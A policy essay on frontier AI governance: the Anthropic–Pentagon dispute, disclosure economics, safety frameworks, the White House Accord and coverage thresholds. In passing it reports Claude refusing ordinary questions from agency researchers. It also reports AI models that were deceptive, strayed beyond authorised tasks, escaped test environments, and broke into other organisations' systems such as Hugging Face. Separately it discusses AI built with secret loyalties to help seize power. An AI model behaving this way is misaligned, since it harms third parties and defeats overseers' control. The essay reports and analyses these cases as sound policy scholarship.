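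In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that the company was essential to national security.

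Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The Treasury and many other agencies cut off access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. Trump gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, which suggests the Pentagon could not easily stop immediately.

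The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no good reason to think Anthropic would do so. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

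On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one in a case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that the Act does not require a supplier to have bad intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at another agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved such refusals.

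On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stands for now, although Steptoe pointed out in October that the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

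The dispute was about both how Claude would behave and who should decide how to use it, and testing can help only with the first question. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and Judge Lin noted that the government's record did not discuss why those tests would fail to reveal hidden biases. Better tests might have shown how often Claude would refuse a military task, and so whether the appeals court's worry was realistic.

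No test of a model could settle what the Pentagon should be allowed to do with it. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a company may turn down military business, but can't become part of military systems and still keep a private veto over lawful operations. That is a fair objection to letting suppliers make military policy. Judge Lin also accepted that the Pentagon can choose another supplier. But in practice, Anthropic's veto was only a clause in a contract. The company had no technical way to enforce its restrictions, could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

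### Illegitimate power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) raise a much larger worry than a disputed contract. In *AI-enabled coups*, they argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A coup normally needs help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Leaders who could replace them with obedient AI systems would no longer need their support.

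Developers could also build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the example of a fully autonomous military robot. A few senior people in a company or government could instead keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, persuade people, design weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, expects the most likely plotters to include heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

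The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power. AI is probably closest to this in cyberattack. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human specialists. But around 50 organisations had Mythos Preview within weeks, and Anthropic expected many other companies to develop equally capable models soon. Plotters with only a few months' lead might not have time to take over a country. They would do better with a model unknown outside the company, which is a reason for evaluators to examine models deployed internally as well as those on sale.

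The Pentagon dispute makes it harder to say who needs oversight. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would help a government rule without its people's cooperation, and it was a company that refused to supply them. A law requiring developers to do whatever officials asked would have prevented that refusal.

Davidson and his co-authors therefore want checks on both developers and governments. They recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. They want governments to oversee frontier developers more closely, but also to set principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers would also make the state less dependent on any one company, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he already had many others. Audits are harder to rely on, because a developer that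 deliberately built in a secret loyalty would try to hide it from the auditors.

### Coercion by the state

Governments can misuse oversight too. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, warned the appeals court in October that its ruling would let administrations punish companies that fell out of favour. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also argued that developers can't keep a commitment to safety if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

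The courts disagree about whether the government retaliated against Anthropic, so the case does not yet prove the officials right. But several facts support their worry. Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and the four-page memo justifying it came only after his announcement. His original order also barred contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic, not just those involving military systems. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

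Anthropic's business prospered in 2026 despite the sanctions. Judge Lin suspended them within a month, and the company could afford to fight two cases at once. A smaller developer facing the same threats might have given in before going to court.

The June export controls are weaker evidence of coercion. Anthropic itself called the order a misunderstanding, and the government soon lifted it. Still, the order shows how much officials could do without publishing a reason. They acted against a single company, gave it no time to prepare, and provided only verbal evidence at first. The company's main product was back on sale before a court could realistically have ruled on the order.

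### Security clearances and limits on discretion

These cases give a government good reasons to want evaluators with security clearances. Judging whether a model helps an attacker is easier for someone who knows what hostile states can already do, and intelligence agencies keep much of that secret. The federal benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities is also classified. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so only people with access to military systems can study how Claude behaves there.

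But much of the best evidence about Mythos came from people who did not need classified knowledge, such as Mozilla's engineers and the security firms that checked the open-source flaws. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models, which did most to calm the alarm in June, required only access to the models. Allowing only evaluators with security clearances to test models would exclude many capable people. Requiring clearances only for tests that use classified information would make more sense.

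Clearances also take time. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, while Mythos 5 was released only about two months after Mythos Preview was announced. A government that wants private evaluators to do classified work would have to start vetting them long before it needs them. It would also have to protect their independence, since officials who dislike an evaluator's findings could threaten to withdraw its clearance. Government testers at the NSA or CAISI would avoid the long wait, but they answer to an administration that may want a particular result.

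The case for limiting officials' discretion is at least as strong. The statute that Judge Lin applied already requires the Pentagon to consult its procurement officials, explain in writing why no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors, but the exclusion stayed in place because a different statute gave it a similar power on easier terms. Careful limits in a new AI law would achieve little if officials could use export controls or procurement rules instead.

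Courts might not fill the gaps. The D.C. Circuit resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because the case involved national security. In April, it refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing the Pentagon's wartime needs against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Congress would therefore have to spell out any limits it wanted judges to enforce. A law letting the government block a model would need, for example, a clear test of danger and a duty to show the developer the evidence, if necessary through staff with security clearances.

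### What publication cannot do

Public disclosure works quite well for some of these problems. A developer can publish who has access to a restricted model and what its contracts forbid. Americans could argue about autonomous weapons and surveillance in early 2026 because Anthropic and the Pentagon had made their disagreement public. Requiring developers to publish these terms would let voters and legislators see when a company limits what the government may do or agrees to remove a limit.

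Disclosure is much less useful for dangerous capabilities, because the most informative details are often the most harmful to publish. Security researchers usually wait 90 days before revealing a new vulnerability, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users have time to update their software. Anthropic therefore published vulnerability totals in May but described only a few of the flaws, including an already fixed one in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. By the time the rest are safe to reveal, the company may have released a stronger model. Outsiders reading the totals must trust either Anthropic or the firms it chose to check them.

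Jailbreaks pose the same problem. Publishing the exact Amazon prompts on 12 June would have shown attackers how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, but keeping them secret meant the public could not tell whether the government had stopped a real danger or overreacted.

Developers could give sensitive details to the government in confidence, and Anthropic has promised to report serious jailbreaks promptly. Confidential reporting would keep those details from attackers, but officials could still misread a report or receive an incomplete one. The June dispute began when Anthropic and the government interpreted a report differently, and they resolved it only after testing the model and its safeguards again.

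## Testing whether voluntary disclosure is enough

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why companies might reveal how good their products are even if no law requires it. Buyers can treat silence as a bad sign, since a company with good results would want to show them. If the same reasoning held for frontier AI, governments could leave disclosure to the developers.

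### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose five developers sell models whose safety is worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to their customers. Customers know the five values, but not which developer has which. Each developer can prove its value or stay silent, and customers pay what they expect the model to be worth.

If all five stay silent, customers pay each the average, 60. The developers worth 80 and 100 can get more by proving their values, so they do. Customers then know that the three silent developers are worth 20, 40 and 60, and pay them only 40 each, so the developer worth 60 discloses. The last two would now get 30 each, so the developer worth 40 discloses too, and customers can infer that the remaining one is worth 20.

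The result can change if disclosure costs money. At a cost of 15, the developers at 100 and 80 still disclose, because they keep 85 and 65. The developer at 60 also discloses, because it keeps 45 and would get only 40 if it stayed silent along with the developers at 40 and 20. The developer at 40 stays silent, because it would keep only 25 by disclosing and customers pay 30 to a silent developer. The developer at 20 stays silent too, and customers overvalue it by 10. Customers would learn all five values if disclosure cost less than 10. If it cost more than 20, the developer at 60 would also stay silent.

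Disclosure does have such drawbacks for AI developers. A detailed account of a dangerous capability can help attackers, and competitors can benefit from learning how a company trains and tests its models. Lawyers may also quote an admission of risk in a lawsuit. In the example, the least safe developers stay silent because of these drawbacks, even though a regulator most needs to hear from them.

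### What the model leaves out

The developers in the example have to prove what they disclose. If the developer at 20 could claim to be worth 100, it would, and customers would soon ignore all such claims. Laws against deception help only when somebody can discover that a claim is false, and outsiders usually can't rerun a developer's tests.

The example also assumes that customers pay for safety. They may well pay for a model that keeps their data private, but most people who benefit when a model refuses to help build a weapon never bought it. Suppose customers would pay for only a tenth of each model's safety, so the five values become 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The safest developer could raise its price from 6 to 10 by disclosing, but it would not spend 15 to gain 4. All five would therefore stay silent, and customers would learn nothing from their silence.

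For voluntary disclosure to be enough, customers must also know that a developer has a result to reveal. If a developer publishes nothing about whether its model can help make a pathogen, customers cannot tell whether it never ran the test or is hiding an alarming result. A developer that fears a bad result therefore has a reason not to run the test.

So developers should publish freely about what their customers pay for, and much less about what protects everyone else.

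### What companies have published

The record fits that prediction fairly well. Starting in July 2023, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on 76% of the answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

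On average, companies satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which are also what it sells. Companies scored much lower on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven had published nothing that counted. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through their testing agreements with what is now CAISI.

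A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company could have kept its promise and still scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some of the eleven companies barely develop models, and any company has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described some of theirs, so security concerns can't fully explain why the others published nothing.

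*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering training data, computing, the model itself and how people use it. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first index in 2023.

Some of that fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition had new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. In 2024 every company submitted its own report and could publish new information in the process, while in 2025 the researchers had to gather the facts on six companies themselves. Even so, Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is large, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* singles it out. And at least one company, AI21 Labs, stopped publishing information it had disclosed in 2024, including its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions.

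IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions than the public before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

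Most of the companies publish many test results, but they seldom give enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the answers will look more capable than it is. A legal duty does not guarantee openness about data either. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published the training-data summaries that EU law requires.

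### How much the safety frameworks promise

A developer should use its safety framework to tell outsiders what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

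The benchmark is deliberately hard, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing AI companies with one another may be fairer. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most frameworks fall well short of commitments that other AI companies have already made.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" where a company would have to decide whether to pause, so an outsider could not show that the company had broken its promise.

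xAI's framework shows what can happen to firmer wording. A draft included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework with the thresholds removed. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share its evaluation results.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, so a company's score could reflect the length or quality of its framework rather than how careful the company was. They also work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third.

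In its July 2026 review of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave no company a grade above C+. Its evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

These scores measure how much an outsider can learn from what companies choose to publish, not how safe the companies are. For a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary disclosure, the former is more useful to know. The studies are not fully independent, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. But a separate team graded the safety frameworks using different criteria and reached a similar conclusion.

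### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of conditional promises. If a model became capable of, say, helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. If it could not introduce them in time, it would pause development and deployment.

Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, no longer includes the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some future ones to its recommendations for the industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which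 it could relax if competitors did not follow, but now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is plausible, but Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. The argument is also hard to limit, since a developer can nearly always point to a competitor who would carry on.

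Anthropic had also found its thresholds less clear than it expected. By early 2026 its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that governments had been slow to act, and that the think tank RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights impossible at present.

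Williams and Freund mention another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Removing the penalty should make its assessments more honest, but it also means that a bad result has fewer consequences.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the most worrying internal models as well as the public ones, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It writes the risk reports itself, and METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in November that the August report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

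The policy requires an outside review only when a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the published report leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether a report leaves out that much. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to ask for a review. In an amendment to its share filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Any heavily redacted report on such a model should now go to an outside reviewer.

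Anthropic has also made promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. But Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about other companies to tell whether either condition is met. These promises would be more useful if its competitors had to disclose more.

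People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change, then came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports.

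The honesty is welcome, but it does not help a government that was relying on the promise. Anthropic's board could withdraw the promise without consulting anyone outside the company, and nobody had a legal right to object.

### What voluntary action does well

Voluntary measures can start quickly. Anthropic's policy appeared two years before California passed its frontier AI law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, and legislators in California, New York and the EU later required developers to have them. If companies had waited for legislation, lawmakers would have had no working examples.

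Companies can also correct their mistakes quickly, at a pace a legislature could hardly match. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, four of them after the big rewrite in February. It redefined its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July because people kept finding cases where the wording did not work well.

The same freedom lets a company relax a rule when it becomes inconvenient. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, Anthropic changed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the threats did not call for such protection, and it may have been right. It recorded the change in a public log, which lets critics notice and dispute it. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies' commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

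Companies sometimes go beyond publishing promises and hold back a model for safety reasons. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

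OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

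OpenAI gave up revenue and left expensive computers idle, though no AI law forced it to do either. This is better evidence of good intentions than any framework, because a careless company can publish a reassuring document as easily as a careful one but would be reluctant to do those things.

It is hard to know how far these decisions generalise. OpenAI made them after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and while Congress was considering new laws, so it had reasons besides the tests to show restraint. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. If it had decided that the model had narrowly passed, nobody outside the company would have known how close the decision was. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with less money, or further behind its competitors, might not have accepted even a short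 delay.

In September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with government testers in the United States and Britain, though no law required it, according to Hersey (2025) in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*. But the way Google DeepMind released new models made campaigners worry that it was failing to keep its public commitments. Hersey described the companies' cooperation as partly an attempt to avoid strict rules. A company with that motive might cooperate less once the threat of regulation had passed.

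### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the latest attempt to make voluntary commitments work. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX joined it on 29 September 2026, agreeing to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, both during training and after release. They also promised to prevent their models from hacking into other systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

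The original text contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is softer, since the White House statement that CNA quotes says each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance.

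These deadlines are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticised for their vague wording, their identical terms for very different companies, and the lack of any way for the public to check compliance. It should at least be easy to find out in January whether a company has hired an auditor.

It will be harder to find out whether the auditor achieved anything. As Stan notes, the companies have set no date for the audits to finish. They have not agreed on how much access auditors will get, and each company chooses its own auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of the auditor's task, which is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what is intended, a weak control could pass if it worked as designed.

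None of the Accord's four commitments requires a company to publish anything. An auditor who found a serious problem would report it to the board committee, which has to make sure the company fixes it, but customers, competitors and the public might never hear about it. Grossman and Milgrom's argument doesn't hold in that case, because buyers would not know which companies had received a bad audit.

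Not every large technology company joined. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. A company that signed can also leave, with no penalty except damage to its reputation.

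### The administration's case for self-policing

President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He argues mainly that the United States is in a race with China and cannot risk slowing down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he has said, according to Business Standard. On this view, the Accord makes models safer without delaying them.

The Accord also argues that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns the trust of its customers and the public. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on good practice, and in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for standards across the industry.

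Trying voluntary disclosure before writing a detailed law makes some sense. Nobody has much experience of auditing a frontier developer's safety controls, and a detailed law written now might require the wrong tests for years. Letting six companies try different auditors could show which methods find real problems. But legislators would learn this only if the companies shared the results, which they have not promised to do.

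The argument about China supports speed more than it supports voluntary rules. A legally required audit takes as long as a voluntary one. A legal requirement would slow a developer down mainly if it came with waiting periods, paperwork or lawsuits, and Congress could write one without most of these. The signatories declared that they would carry out these controls and audits whether or not anyone required it. If they mean that, a law requiring the same things would add little to their work and would also bind developers that did not sign.

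Customers' trust is a better argument for relying on voluntary disclosure with some risks than with others. A bank that uses Claude to handle its accounts will leave if the model leaks the bank's data, and Anthropic knows this. But customers' trust does not protect bystanders such as Hugging Face. Companies also care about their reputations with the wider public, and bad publicity probably played some part in OpenAI's pauses. Bad publicity only follows when people find out about an incident, though, and much of what they know about the 2026 incidents came from the developers' own reports.

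The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the White House set up voluntary government testing of new models in June, then apparently reversed course in September by endorsing self-policing. A draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release. After objections from industry and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, the signed order allowed 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Companies could decline to take part under either version, and a government that relies on voluntary cooperation has to offer terms they will accept.

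### Anthropic's change of position

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a system card for each new model, and certify that they had followed the framework. It opposed going much further. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

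Even then, Anthropic did not think that voluntary disclosure was enough. It wanted a law partly so that companies could not stop publishing as their models became more powerful. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would also have banned intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, with civil penalties for serious violations and 30 days for a company to correct them. In the five-developer example, the proposal would have required the developers to disclose and penalized them for lying, but it would not have given anyone outside a company the means to check its claims.

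Anthropic expected these disclosures to help policymakers decide whether they needed stricter rules. Eleven months later, in June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI was advancing so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The company now wants developers to submit to independent evaluation, and governments to have the power to block dangerous releases. The paper's main example was Mythos Preview.

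The shift fits the reasons Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to pause. If one careful company can't make the industry safe, someone has to impose requirements on the others. In March, Williams and Freund had argued that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic had to push harder for regulation than it was. The June proposal partly addressed their criticism.

Anthropic has a stake in the rules it recommends. It had already built many of the safeguards and reports that it wants to make compulsory, so new rules might cost it less than they cost a competitor. But it also asked for penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue and for the government to have the power to stop Anthropic's own releases. Tests still become obsolete quickly, which was Anthropic's main worry in 2025. In its work on biological risk, a trial could not keep up with new models, which suggests that the problem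 has become worse. An independent evaluator would face the same problem.

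## Deciding which companies and models are covered

A law that requires disclosure or testing has to define who must comply. A narrow definition can miss a dangerous developer, while a broad one takes up scarce evaluators' time with harmless models. Lawmakers can base the definition on the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, or what the model can do, and most combine the first two.

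### Computation, money and capability

Training computation is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply.

The computation used to train a model is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that generates artificial training data, or the repeated part of a failed run. If a model keeps learning after its release, there may never be a final total. Two states could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether a model is covered. A developer near the threshold would prefer a method that kept it below.

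Outsiders also struggle to check how much compute developers use for training. CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The top group included no Claude or Gemini model, although Anthropic and Google are clearly at the frontier. In November, President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Public estimates probably miss many large training runs, so a regulator would need the power to demand the developers' own figures.

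Revenue and spending are easier to audit, and they change less suddenly. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a company may earn a lot from a harmless model. Research spending is a better guide to how powerful a company's next model might be.

A capability trigger depends on test results. Executive Order 14409 uses one, based on cyber abilities, for its voluntary reviews. Such a trigger could catch a small but powerful model that a computation threshold would miss. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers could avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous abilities. A law can avoid this problem by using computation or money to decide who must run tests, and the results to decide what else those developers must do.

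### The thresholds

The EU AI Act has two computation thresholds and no revenue test. Providers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10^25 FLOP, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The EU AI Office can apply these additional duties to a particular model below 10^25 FLOP.

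According to CSIS, California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26 FLOP whose developers had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York adopted the same test. The discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 also uses it, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill based on the draft's safety rules, replaces that single test with three tiers. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It is a "large" frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

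Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model it releases and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Only very large developers would have to hire an IVO to judge whether their framework is good enough.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would instead cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research and development spending exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic suggested that lawmakers might later add a capability threshold, because dangerous models may become possible with less computation.

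### Three invented developers

These tests can give different results for the same company. Suppose developer A has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and, over three years, has earned $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI. Developer B has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and earns $600 million a year from AI. Developer C has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion over three years. It publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

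| Rule | Training computation | Money test | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | 10^25 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue in the previous year | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion research spending a year | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | None for the lowest tier; revenue and spending over three years for the others | Yes, very large | No | Yes, large |

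A is covered under every test. B is covered under Anthropic's test because its model is above 10^25 and its revenue is above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would not cover B, regardless of its revenue, because B's model is below 10^26.

C is well above both computation thresholds. It doesn't meet Anthropic's test because its revenue is too low and its spending averages only about $670 million a year. But it easily meets the FRONTIER Act's conditions for a large developer, with $300 million of revenue and $2 billion of spending over three years.

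C used almost seven times as much computation as B. If computation is even a rough guide to capability, Anthropic's test covers the weaker model and exempts the stronger one, which anyone can download. C would be covered only in years when it spent more than $1 billion. Lowering the threshold to $1 billion of spending over three years would keep C covered for as long as it kept spending at that rate.

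The FRONTIER Act handles this pair better if computation is a good indicator of danger. If it isn't, the bill could leave a serious threat uncovered, because it would not cover B even if a test showed that B's model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Thresholds that can only rise

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a Commerce Department official could raise the computation, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the official would have to review them and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted.

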